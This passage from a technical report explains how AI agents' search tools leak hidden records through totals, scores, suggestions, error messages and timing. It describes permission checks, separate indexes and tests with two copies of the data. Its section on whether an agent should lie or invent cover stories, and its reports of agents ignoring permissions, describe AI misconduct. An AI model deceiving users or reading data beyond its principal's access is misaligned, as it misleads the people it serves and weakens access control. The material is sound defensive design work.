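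A notice can also get lost before it reaches the reader. One agent may pass its conclusion to a second, which puts it in a report without the notice, and a later step may then treat the conclusion as an established fact. Tallam recommends keeping information about access limits close to the answer instead of burying it in logs. A developer could have ordinary software attach the notice to the final report instead of relying on each model to copy it.

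### Gap reports for open categories and notices to owners

The existence of many restricted records isn't secret. Everyone knows that each employee has a payroll record, and both sides of a transaction may know that the seller's lawyers hold a privileged file. In these cases, saying exactly which records are missing from an answer reveals nothing secret and helps far more than a general notice. The company's policy only has to allow the agent to disclose that these records exist, as it could for the total number of documents.

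Reporting gaps precisely for some categories can mislead users into thinking nothing is missing from the others. If the agent regularly says "two payroll files are missing from this answer", the engineer may assume that an answer without such a line is complete. The constant notice therefore has to stay on every answer, including those with a gap report. Moving a record from open to secret is also risky, because anyone who saw it in earlier gap reports may notice that it has disappeared.

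Withholding an answer needs the same care. In half of the benchmark's tasks, the rules forbid a partial answer if evidence is missing. If that evidence is in secret records, refusing to answer would reveal that the records exist, so a company should apply such a rule only to records that users are allowed to know exist.

A third option is to tell the owner of the hidden record. When the engineer's agent asks about the maintenance contract, the tool could alert the head of personnel, who knows about the plan. The engineer sees the same answer as at Birch. The head of personnel can then share the plan, ask the engineer's manager to delay the contract, or do nothing. Any visible action may reveal something, but someone who knows the stakes decides whether to take it, as in Sandhu and Jajodia's solution for the starship.

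This is the only option in the table that can prevent the bad contract without routinely disclosing the plan. It has costs of its own:

- **Volume.** If 200 employees' agents each run 50 searches a day and 1% of them match a secret record, owners receive 100 alerts a day. Limiting alerts to questions about signing, hiring or spending would make them manageable.
- **Privacy.** The head of personnel learns what employees are asking about, which could discourage an employee from researching a complaint against a manager.
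- **Side channels.** The alert must not delay the engineer's answer or appear in a log that the engineer can read.

A company can also keep the information for later review. Tallam (2026), in *The Khipu Problem*, suggests recording which evidence an AI system used, which it could have used but didn't, and which its permissions kept it from reading. An auditor could then tell a careless recommendation from one that was reasonable given what the agent could read. The record would help assign responsibility, but only after the engineer had signed the contract. The entries on evidence the agent couldn't read would also describe hidden information, so the company would have to protect those entries as carefully as the plan itself.

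### Whether an agent should state a falsehood

Suppose the engineer asks directly whether there is a redundancy plan. If the agent replies "No, there isn't" at both companies, it passes the two-company test, but it misinforms the engineer at Alder, where there is a plan. Refusing to answer passes only if the agent also refuses at Birch, where it has nothing to protect and could have given the engineer a true answer.

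Researchers have studied this choice as controlled query evaluation, which *Enhancing cooperativity in controlled query evaluation over ontologies* (Bonatti, Cima and colleagues, 2025) describes as protecting secrets by rejecting queries or adjusting the answers. *Lying versus refusal for known potential secrets* (Biskup and Bonatti, 2001) compared the two approaches. Biskup and Weibert studied refusal on the assumption that the user knows which facts the system protects and how it decides what to refuse. In their medical example, the user must always be able to believe it possible that a patient does not have AIDS. This guarantee is weaker than noninterference because it allows a user to be 99% sure that the patient has AIDS.

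Lies are hard to keep consistent. If an agent falsely denies that there is a plan for engineering and then that there is one for sales, it must also deny that there is a plan for either department, because a truthful answer would reveal that at least one earlier denial was false. A language model that makes up each denial as it goes will probably contradict itself eventually, especially if several agents answer questions about the same secret.

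The stronger objection is that a lie protects the plan no better than an honest constant reply does. If the engineer knows that the agent would say "no" in either case, the reply carries no information, and an engineer who thought a plan 30% likely should still think so afterwards. The lie's only additional effect is to make people who don't know the policy believe something false. Once the policy becomes known, employees at Birch can't rely on a truthful "no" either.

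An agent can usually avoid the dilemma by saying "I found no redundancy plan in the documents you may read." That sentence is true at both companies and doesn't reveal whether a plan exists. An agent with only the engineer's permissions can easily say this, because it doesn't know about the plan. Saying "There is no redundancy plan" would be a mistake even at Birch, where it is true, because the agent would be relying on only 600 of 1,000 documents. Companies have a good reason not to give an agent more access than the person it is talking to, because that is mainly when it would be tempted to lie.

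A cover story is easiest to justify when withholding the answer would itself look suspicious. Everyone can see the Enterprise leave, so a blank destination may prompt more speculation than a plausible false one. Some organisations may decide that such a secret justifies deception, but an agent shouldn't invent a cover story on its own. A named person who knows the true value and can answer for the consequences should decide, as in Sandhu and Jajodia's rule that a cleared user must request the second version.

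Agents also make planted cover stories more dangerous. The engineer's agent cannot recognise a false staffing forecast among its 600 documents, so it may repeat the forecast as fact and use it to justify the maintenance contract. It may also copy the figures into budgets and project plans, where they will remain after the company announces the redundancies and corrects the original forecast.

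## Designing and testing agent tools against inference

Most leaks through an agent's tools happen because the tool uses a hidden document to prepare an answer before checking whether the user may read that document. Where the permission check happens therefore matters more than any later repair. A designer can put the check in the model's instructions, after the search, inside the query, or in the storage itself by giving restricted documents their own index.

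### Leaving permission to a model

The loosest arrangement gives the engineer's agent all 1,000 documents and a prompt describing what the engineer may know. The agent can open the redundancy plan without having to infer anything, so the company depends on the agent not to reveal its contents.

*EAIR* (2026), a study of companies' agents working together, tested whether agents check permissions on their own initiative. One agent passed a request to a specialist agent, whose tool returned protected personnel, finance or security data. The specialist could ask who had made the request and what that person was allowed to see. Across ten models, specialists asked questions in only six of 90 runs, and only after reading the protected data. All eight questions concerned business matters, such as which financial year applied. The replies included the requester's identity and permissions, but no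 specialist used them to decide what to withhold. The set-up encouraged specialists to trust colleagues and answer completely, so agents in ordinary use may do better.

Explicitly telling a model not to reveal hidden data may not help much either. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports an experiment where a prompt forbade four models from revealing facts available only from the database. With the prompt, the share of hidden facts an attacker recovered over seven queries changed by −5.4 to +2.5 percentage points, depending on the model. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the results are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

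A separate model can check whether questions and answers suit the role of the person asking, as in *ARBITER* (2025). According to the survey, *ARBITER* judged 85% of 389 queries correctly and had an F1 score of 0.89, where 1 would mean no missed violations and no false alarms. A fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. With one model, DeepSeek-r1, checking only the answers gave an accuracy of 52%.

A filter that checks an agent's answers may need to contain the secret in order to recognise it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of outdated facts in agents' memory, gave its output filter the text of the withdrawn facts for this reason. The company then has to protect the filter as well. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) recommends using permissions to restrict the search itself, so that the model never receives data it isn't allowed to use.

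### Checking after the search

According to the documentation of OpenFGA, open-source software for managing permissions, the most common approach is to search the vector database first and check permissions afterwards. The survey reports that this approach exposes unauthorised material in 86.1% of queries, a figure from Rohith Namboothiri's *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026). The survey's appendix shows that this figure refers to forbidden passages that the search retrieved, not passages that appeared in answers. Leak rates for the answers, measured by matching keywords, were 41.3% and 29.5%. Checking permissions first reduced all these rates to zero. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) summarises Namboothiri as arguing that permission checks must come before any component that uses machine learning.

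These figures all concern forbidden text, not what an agent could infer from a total or a short list after the filter had removed every forbidden passage. The 86.1% is still a rough guide to how often hidden documents could have affected the length, order or timing of an answer, but it would change with the share of documents hidden and the questions asked.

### Checking inside the query

The survey also reports that row-level security cut leakage between tenants (customers or departments that share a system) from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The figures come from *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026), which used a test store of 50,000 documents and 20 tenants. The 0.2% is two queries in which simulated bugs in the application's filter let through another tenant's documents. If the two designs were equally likely to leak, there would be a one-in-four chance of both leaks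 occurring in the one without row-level security.

The case for the second design therefore rests on its structure. One database applies the tenant condition and runs the search together, so no separate filter can fail. But the query printed in the paper uses an ordinary condition that names the tenant, which a developer could forget to include. Row-level security would still apply in that case because it attaches the rule to the table. The test also counted only documents that reached the wrong tenant, so a tool that returned the right documents with a total covering all 20 tenants would have scored zero too.

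Filtering inside the query can also be faster. For searches with a date condition, Budigi and Sirigiri reported that it reduced the median time from 9.63 to 0.75 milliseconds, although the slower figure came from a simulation of two separate systems.

In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) found that searches without permission checks returned another tenant's data in 98% to 100% of probes, and that adding checks eliminated these leaks. Their threat model excludes timing and cache side channels, so their result doesn't cover inference. Their system applies the tenant filter during the vector search if the database supports it. Otherwise it filters afterwards, which keeps forbidden text out of the results but loses more permitted results as the collection grows.

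Putting the condition inside the query doesn't guarantee that the database applies it first, as the timing leak in PostgreSQL showed. Espiritu and Cash repeated that timing test on a hospital table of one million patients, where each doctor could see only one clinic's patients. The test was 100% accurate on a quiet system.

The researchers closed this leak by sorting each index by clinic first and rewriting the access rule so that the database could use that order. PostgreSQL then searched only the doctor's own clinic, and the timing test was right 49% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing. Either change alone left the test 100% accurate. An administrator who made only one might reasonably have thought the problem solved, so it is worth inspecting the database's execution plan, as the researchers did.

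This repair suits rules based on a single column, such as a clinic or department. It doesn't suit rules with complicated logic for each row, and it slows searches by staff who may see every clinic. Espiritu and Cash also showed that flexible queries make a leak much worse, because ranges and combined conditions let them recover complete hidden records instead of testing one guess at a time. An agent's tool should therefore accept only the filters its job requires.

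### Separate indexes and missing labels

If an index contains only documents the user may read, hidden documents don't contribute to its totals, word statistics or search time. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a security review of the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting agents to tools), cites Amazon's advice to keep each tenant's data apart with either separate indexes or filters.

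The main problem with separate indexes is how many a company might need. If it can share a document with any combination of ten departments, there are 1,023 possible audiences, and an employee in one department might have to search 512 indexes. Most companies use far fewer combinations, but a separate index for every audience is rarely practical. It is easier to manage a few indexes for the most sensitive categories and filter results within the other indexes. Separate indexes also don't help if users share a cache or a busy machine.

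All these arrangements depend on correct labels. In the survey's experiment, researchers removed the permission labels from 12.5% of documents and compared two policies. When the system treated unlabelled documents as readable, 12.5% of the forbidden documents got through, and models copied long passages from between 9.4% and 12.5% of them. When it treated unlabelled documents as hidden, none got through. The quality score for ordinary answers fell slightly, from a range of 0.250–0.369 across models to 0.226–0.349. Hiding unlabelled documents is the better default, but it can't detect a document with the wrong label.

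### Reviewing a search response

Once the check is in the right place, the designer should review everything the search tool sends back:

| Field | Decision | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Compute from readable data | Fill the result slots only with readable documents |
| Total | Compute from readable data | Coarsen any total for the whole store |
| Next-page marker | Keep | Encrypt it and count only readable documents |
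| Score | Drop | The order is usually enough |
| Facet counts | Compute from readable data | Omit categories with no readable documents |
| Suggestions | Compute from readable data | A suggested word may itself be the secret |
| Error | Keep | Use one message for hidden and non-existent documents |
| Duration | Drop | Also remove it from logs the agent can read |

An agent may use the score to decide whether a result is relevant or whether to keep searching, so removing it can make those decisions harder. The tool could replace the score with a label such as "strong match", as long as it calculates the label using only documents the agent can read. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes confidence scores among the features that attackers can use to infer whether a document is in a collection.

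Suggestions include spelling corrections and completions of half-typed words. If the tool builds them from all 1,000 documents, typing "redun" could produce "redundancy programme 2027". Removing the visible suggestions may not be enough, because Espiritu and Cash found that completion queries in the search engines Elasticsearch and OpenSearch gave readable documents scores that depended on hidden words. The tool should also block these queries unless it can run them on readable text alone.

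Coarsening is the weakest of these choices because a rounded figure still changes at some point. Suppose the tool rounds the size of the store to the nearest hundred, and the true total is 1,030. An agent that can save notes to the store adds them one at a time, and after the 20th the displayed figure jumps from 1,000 to 1,100. The agent can then work out that the store held 1,030 documents before it started. Updating the figure only once a quarter makes this much harder.

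A tool's specification can reveal hidden data before an agent runs a search. The specification may list the values that a filter accepts, such as project names. If the software generates that list from the full database, every agent receives the names of confidential projects, such as "Closure of the northern site". The list should contain only the projects that the user may see.

Search engines also return fields that nobody requested, including warnings, debugging details and the date of the last update to the index. The tool should build its response from a short list of approved fields instead of deleting those known to be risky. A field added in a software update then won't reach the agent until somebody has reviewed it.

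### Testing with different hidden data

A company can test for noninterference by setting up two copies of its system with the same readable documents and different hidden ones. The company runs the same permitted queries on both and compares everything the agent could observe.

The test should examine the tool rather than the agent's answers. A language model can give different answers to identical input, so a difference in wording is weak evidence of a leak.

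Each change to the hidden documents tests for different leaks:

- Replacing the redundancy plan with a catering contract of similar length shows whether one document can reveal its existence.
- Removing all 400 hidden documents tests totals, empty result slots and page markers.
- Adding "redundancy" to 40 hidden documents tests scores, ranking and suggestions.
- Making the hidden documents much longer tests average-length statistics and response time.
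- Adding a hidden case for employee 2071 and then trying to open another tests uniqueness errors.
- Having a different user run the same search first tests shared caches.

The company should build both copies from scratch. The survey describes research by Chakraborttii and colleagues in which deleted vectors stayed in an index until somebody rebuilt it, and attackers could turn those vectors back into text. Deleting the plan from a copy of the live system might therefore leave traces that make the two copies look more alike than they should.

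Before comparing responses, the tester has to remove harmless differences, such as the current time and random request numbers. An encrypted page marker may differ on every request, so the tester should decrypt it and compare the contents. Counts with added noise also vary, so the tester has to collect many answers from each copy and check that their distributions differ by no more than the privacy setting allows.

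Past searches are a good source of test queries. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, reports preliminary evidence from a company's AI platform that ordinary use, not just attacks, causes authorization failures. Because agents adapt their searches, the tester should let an agent complete whole jobs on the first copy and replay its tool calls on the second. Testing only single queries can be misleading. In the survey's experiment with a filter that blocked copied phrases, an attacker recovered 3.3% of hidden facts from one model after one query and 48.3% after three.

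Testing for timing leaks requires repeated measurements on a quiet system. Espiritu and Cash also tested a simpler access rule that caused less delay. On a quiet database, the timing test identified hidden records with 73% accuracy from one measurement of each type and 96% from eight. With the processor 95% busy, those figures fell to 50% and 60%, so a company that took only one measurement of each type under that load would have found no leak.

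If random delays have a standard deviation of 1 millisecond, 10,000 measurements on each copy will usually reveal a difference of about 35 microseconds or more. That would be enough to detect the half-millisecond delay Dar and colleagues found in PostgreSQL, but probably not the 18-microsecond delay they found in SQL Server.

The tester should also add a known leak, such as a total that includes hidden documents, to check that the test detects it. The survey describes an experiment on clinical notes in which an attack recovered almost nothing even from the unprotected system. If the attack had also recovered little from a protected system, that would only have shown that the attack was weak.

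### What a passed test can't show

Suppose 10,000 randomly chosen past searches give identical responses on both copies. If a share *p* of such searches leaked, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)^10,000, which is below 5% when *p* is more than about 3 in 10,000. The company can therefore be 95% confident that no more than 0.03% of ordinary searches leak under the hidden-data change it tested. If its agents run 10,000 searches a day, that still allows about three leaks a day.

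The figure doesn't apply to curious users, who don't search at random and may look for exactly the unusual queries that leak. Tests also can't cover every possible set of hidden documents. A designer who needs a guarantee for all queries has to prove it from how the tool works, for instance by showing that the search process can't access hidden documents.

A test can also miss a channel that nobody thought to record. If the tester compares only the text of the responses, the test will miss differences in timing or log files. It will also miss a document wrongly labelled as readable, because the label is the same in both copies. Finally, it will miss anything the engineer's agent infers by combining records it is allowed to read.

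Test results may no longer be valid after a software update, a new access rule or a change in the size of the store, so the company should rerun the test after each of these changes. Size matters because a database can choose a different execution plan for a larger table.

### Comparing the defences

Defences differ in whom they stop: a curious user, an agent that strays without being asked, or an outsider who plants instructions.

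| Defence | Channels | What may still leak | Main cost | Helps against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering before ranking | Totals, empty slots, page gaps | Scores and order from shared statistics, timing | Slower or less complete vector search | All three |
| Separate indexes | The same, plus scores, order and most timing | Shared caches and machines | Storage and searching several indexes | All three |
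| Word statistics from readable or public text | Scores and order | Every other channel | Extra computation or slightly worse ranking | All three |
| Noise with a privacy budget | Counts that include hidden records | Facts that affect many records | Inexact counts, and eventually none | All three |
| Minimum group sizes | Small counts | Anything a tracker can isolate | Missing figures for small groups | Straying agents, partly |
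| Padding | Result counts seen by other people | Anything the searcher can infer from another channel | Irrelevant documents to read | None directly; stops people comparing accounts |
| One message for hidden and missing records | Refusals and errors | Timing, uniqueness checks | Harder troubleshooting | All three |
| Removing timing figures | Times shown to the model | Times measured by the user or by code | Harder performance checks | Straying agents and outsiders |
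| Fixed response times | Most timing | Searches that exceed the limit | Slower answers | All three |
| Shared query limits | Slow extraction through any channel | Short facts | Interrupted work | Curious users and outsiders |
| Information-flow tracking | Messages and actions that carry restricted data | What the user sees, number of actions | Blocked tasks | Outsiders, and straying agents that share findings |

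The defences that help in all three situations mostly change what the tool computes or returns. They work whatever the agent is trying to do. Query limits and information-flow tracking are better as a second layer, especially for outside tools that the company can't change.

Adding noise is worth the loss of accuracy only when agents need figures that include hidden records. For a search tool, counting only the documents the agent can read is simpler and gives an exact answer.

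### Rebuilding the engineer's search tool

Suppose 150 of the company's 400 hidden documents are personnel, payroll and board files, including the redundancy plan. The company moves them to a second index that has no connection to the engineer's search tool. The other 250 stay in the shared index because different teams need different combinations of them.

The company stores a list of the documents each employee may read, and updates it whenever a document or permission changes. The engineer's search goes directly to the 600 documents on their list and calculates word statistics from those alone. With so few documents, the tool can compare a query with each one and doesn't need an approximate vector index. The tool sends every response one second after the request. A store with millions of documents would need an index that supports filtering, and a check of its execution plan.

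The agent can filter by date, department and document type. The tool returns up to five documents, the number of readable matches, an encrypted page marker and the same notice every time that other documents may be relevant. It adds a gap report only for categories, such as payroll, whose existence is not secret.

If the engineer can read only one document containing "redundancy", the pump specification, the change looks like this:

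| What the agent sees | Old tool at Alder | Old tool at Birch | New tool at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | "1 of 2 matches shown" | "1 of 1 matches shown" | "1 match you may read" |
| Score of the pump specification | 6.81 | 7.21 | None |
| Reply to a request for the redundancy plan | "Permission denied" | "Not found" | "This document does not exist or you do not have access to it" |
| Response time | Slightly longer | Slightly shorter | One second |

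The head of personnel can search both indexes. The tool lists the results from each index separately, because each index calculates its scores from different documents and merging the results could give a misleading order. Having two lists to read is a small inconvenience for the few people with this access and their agents.

The company tests the new tool every night on two copies of the store, using past searches and all six changes to the hidden data. If a response differs between the copies, the company turns off the affected field until somebody finds the cause. The room calendar, the staff directory and the payroll tool each need their own version of this test, because the engineer's agent can use them too.
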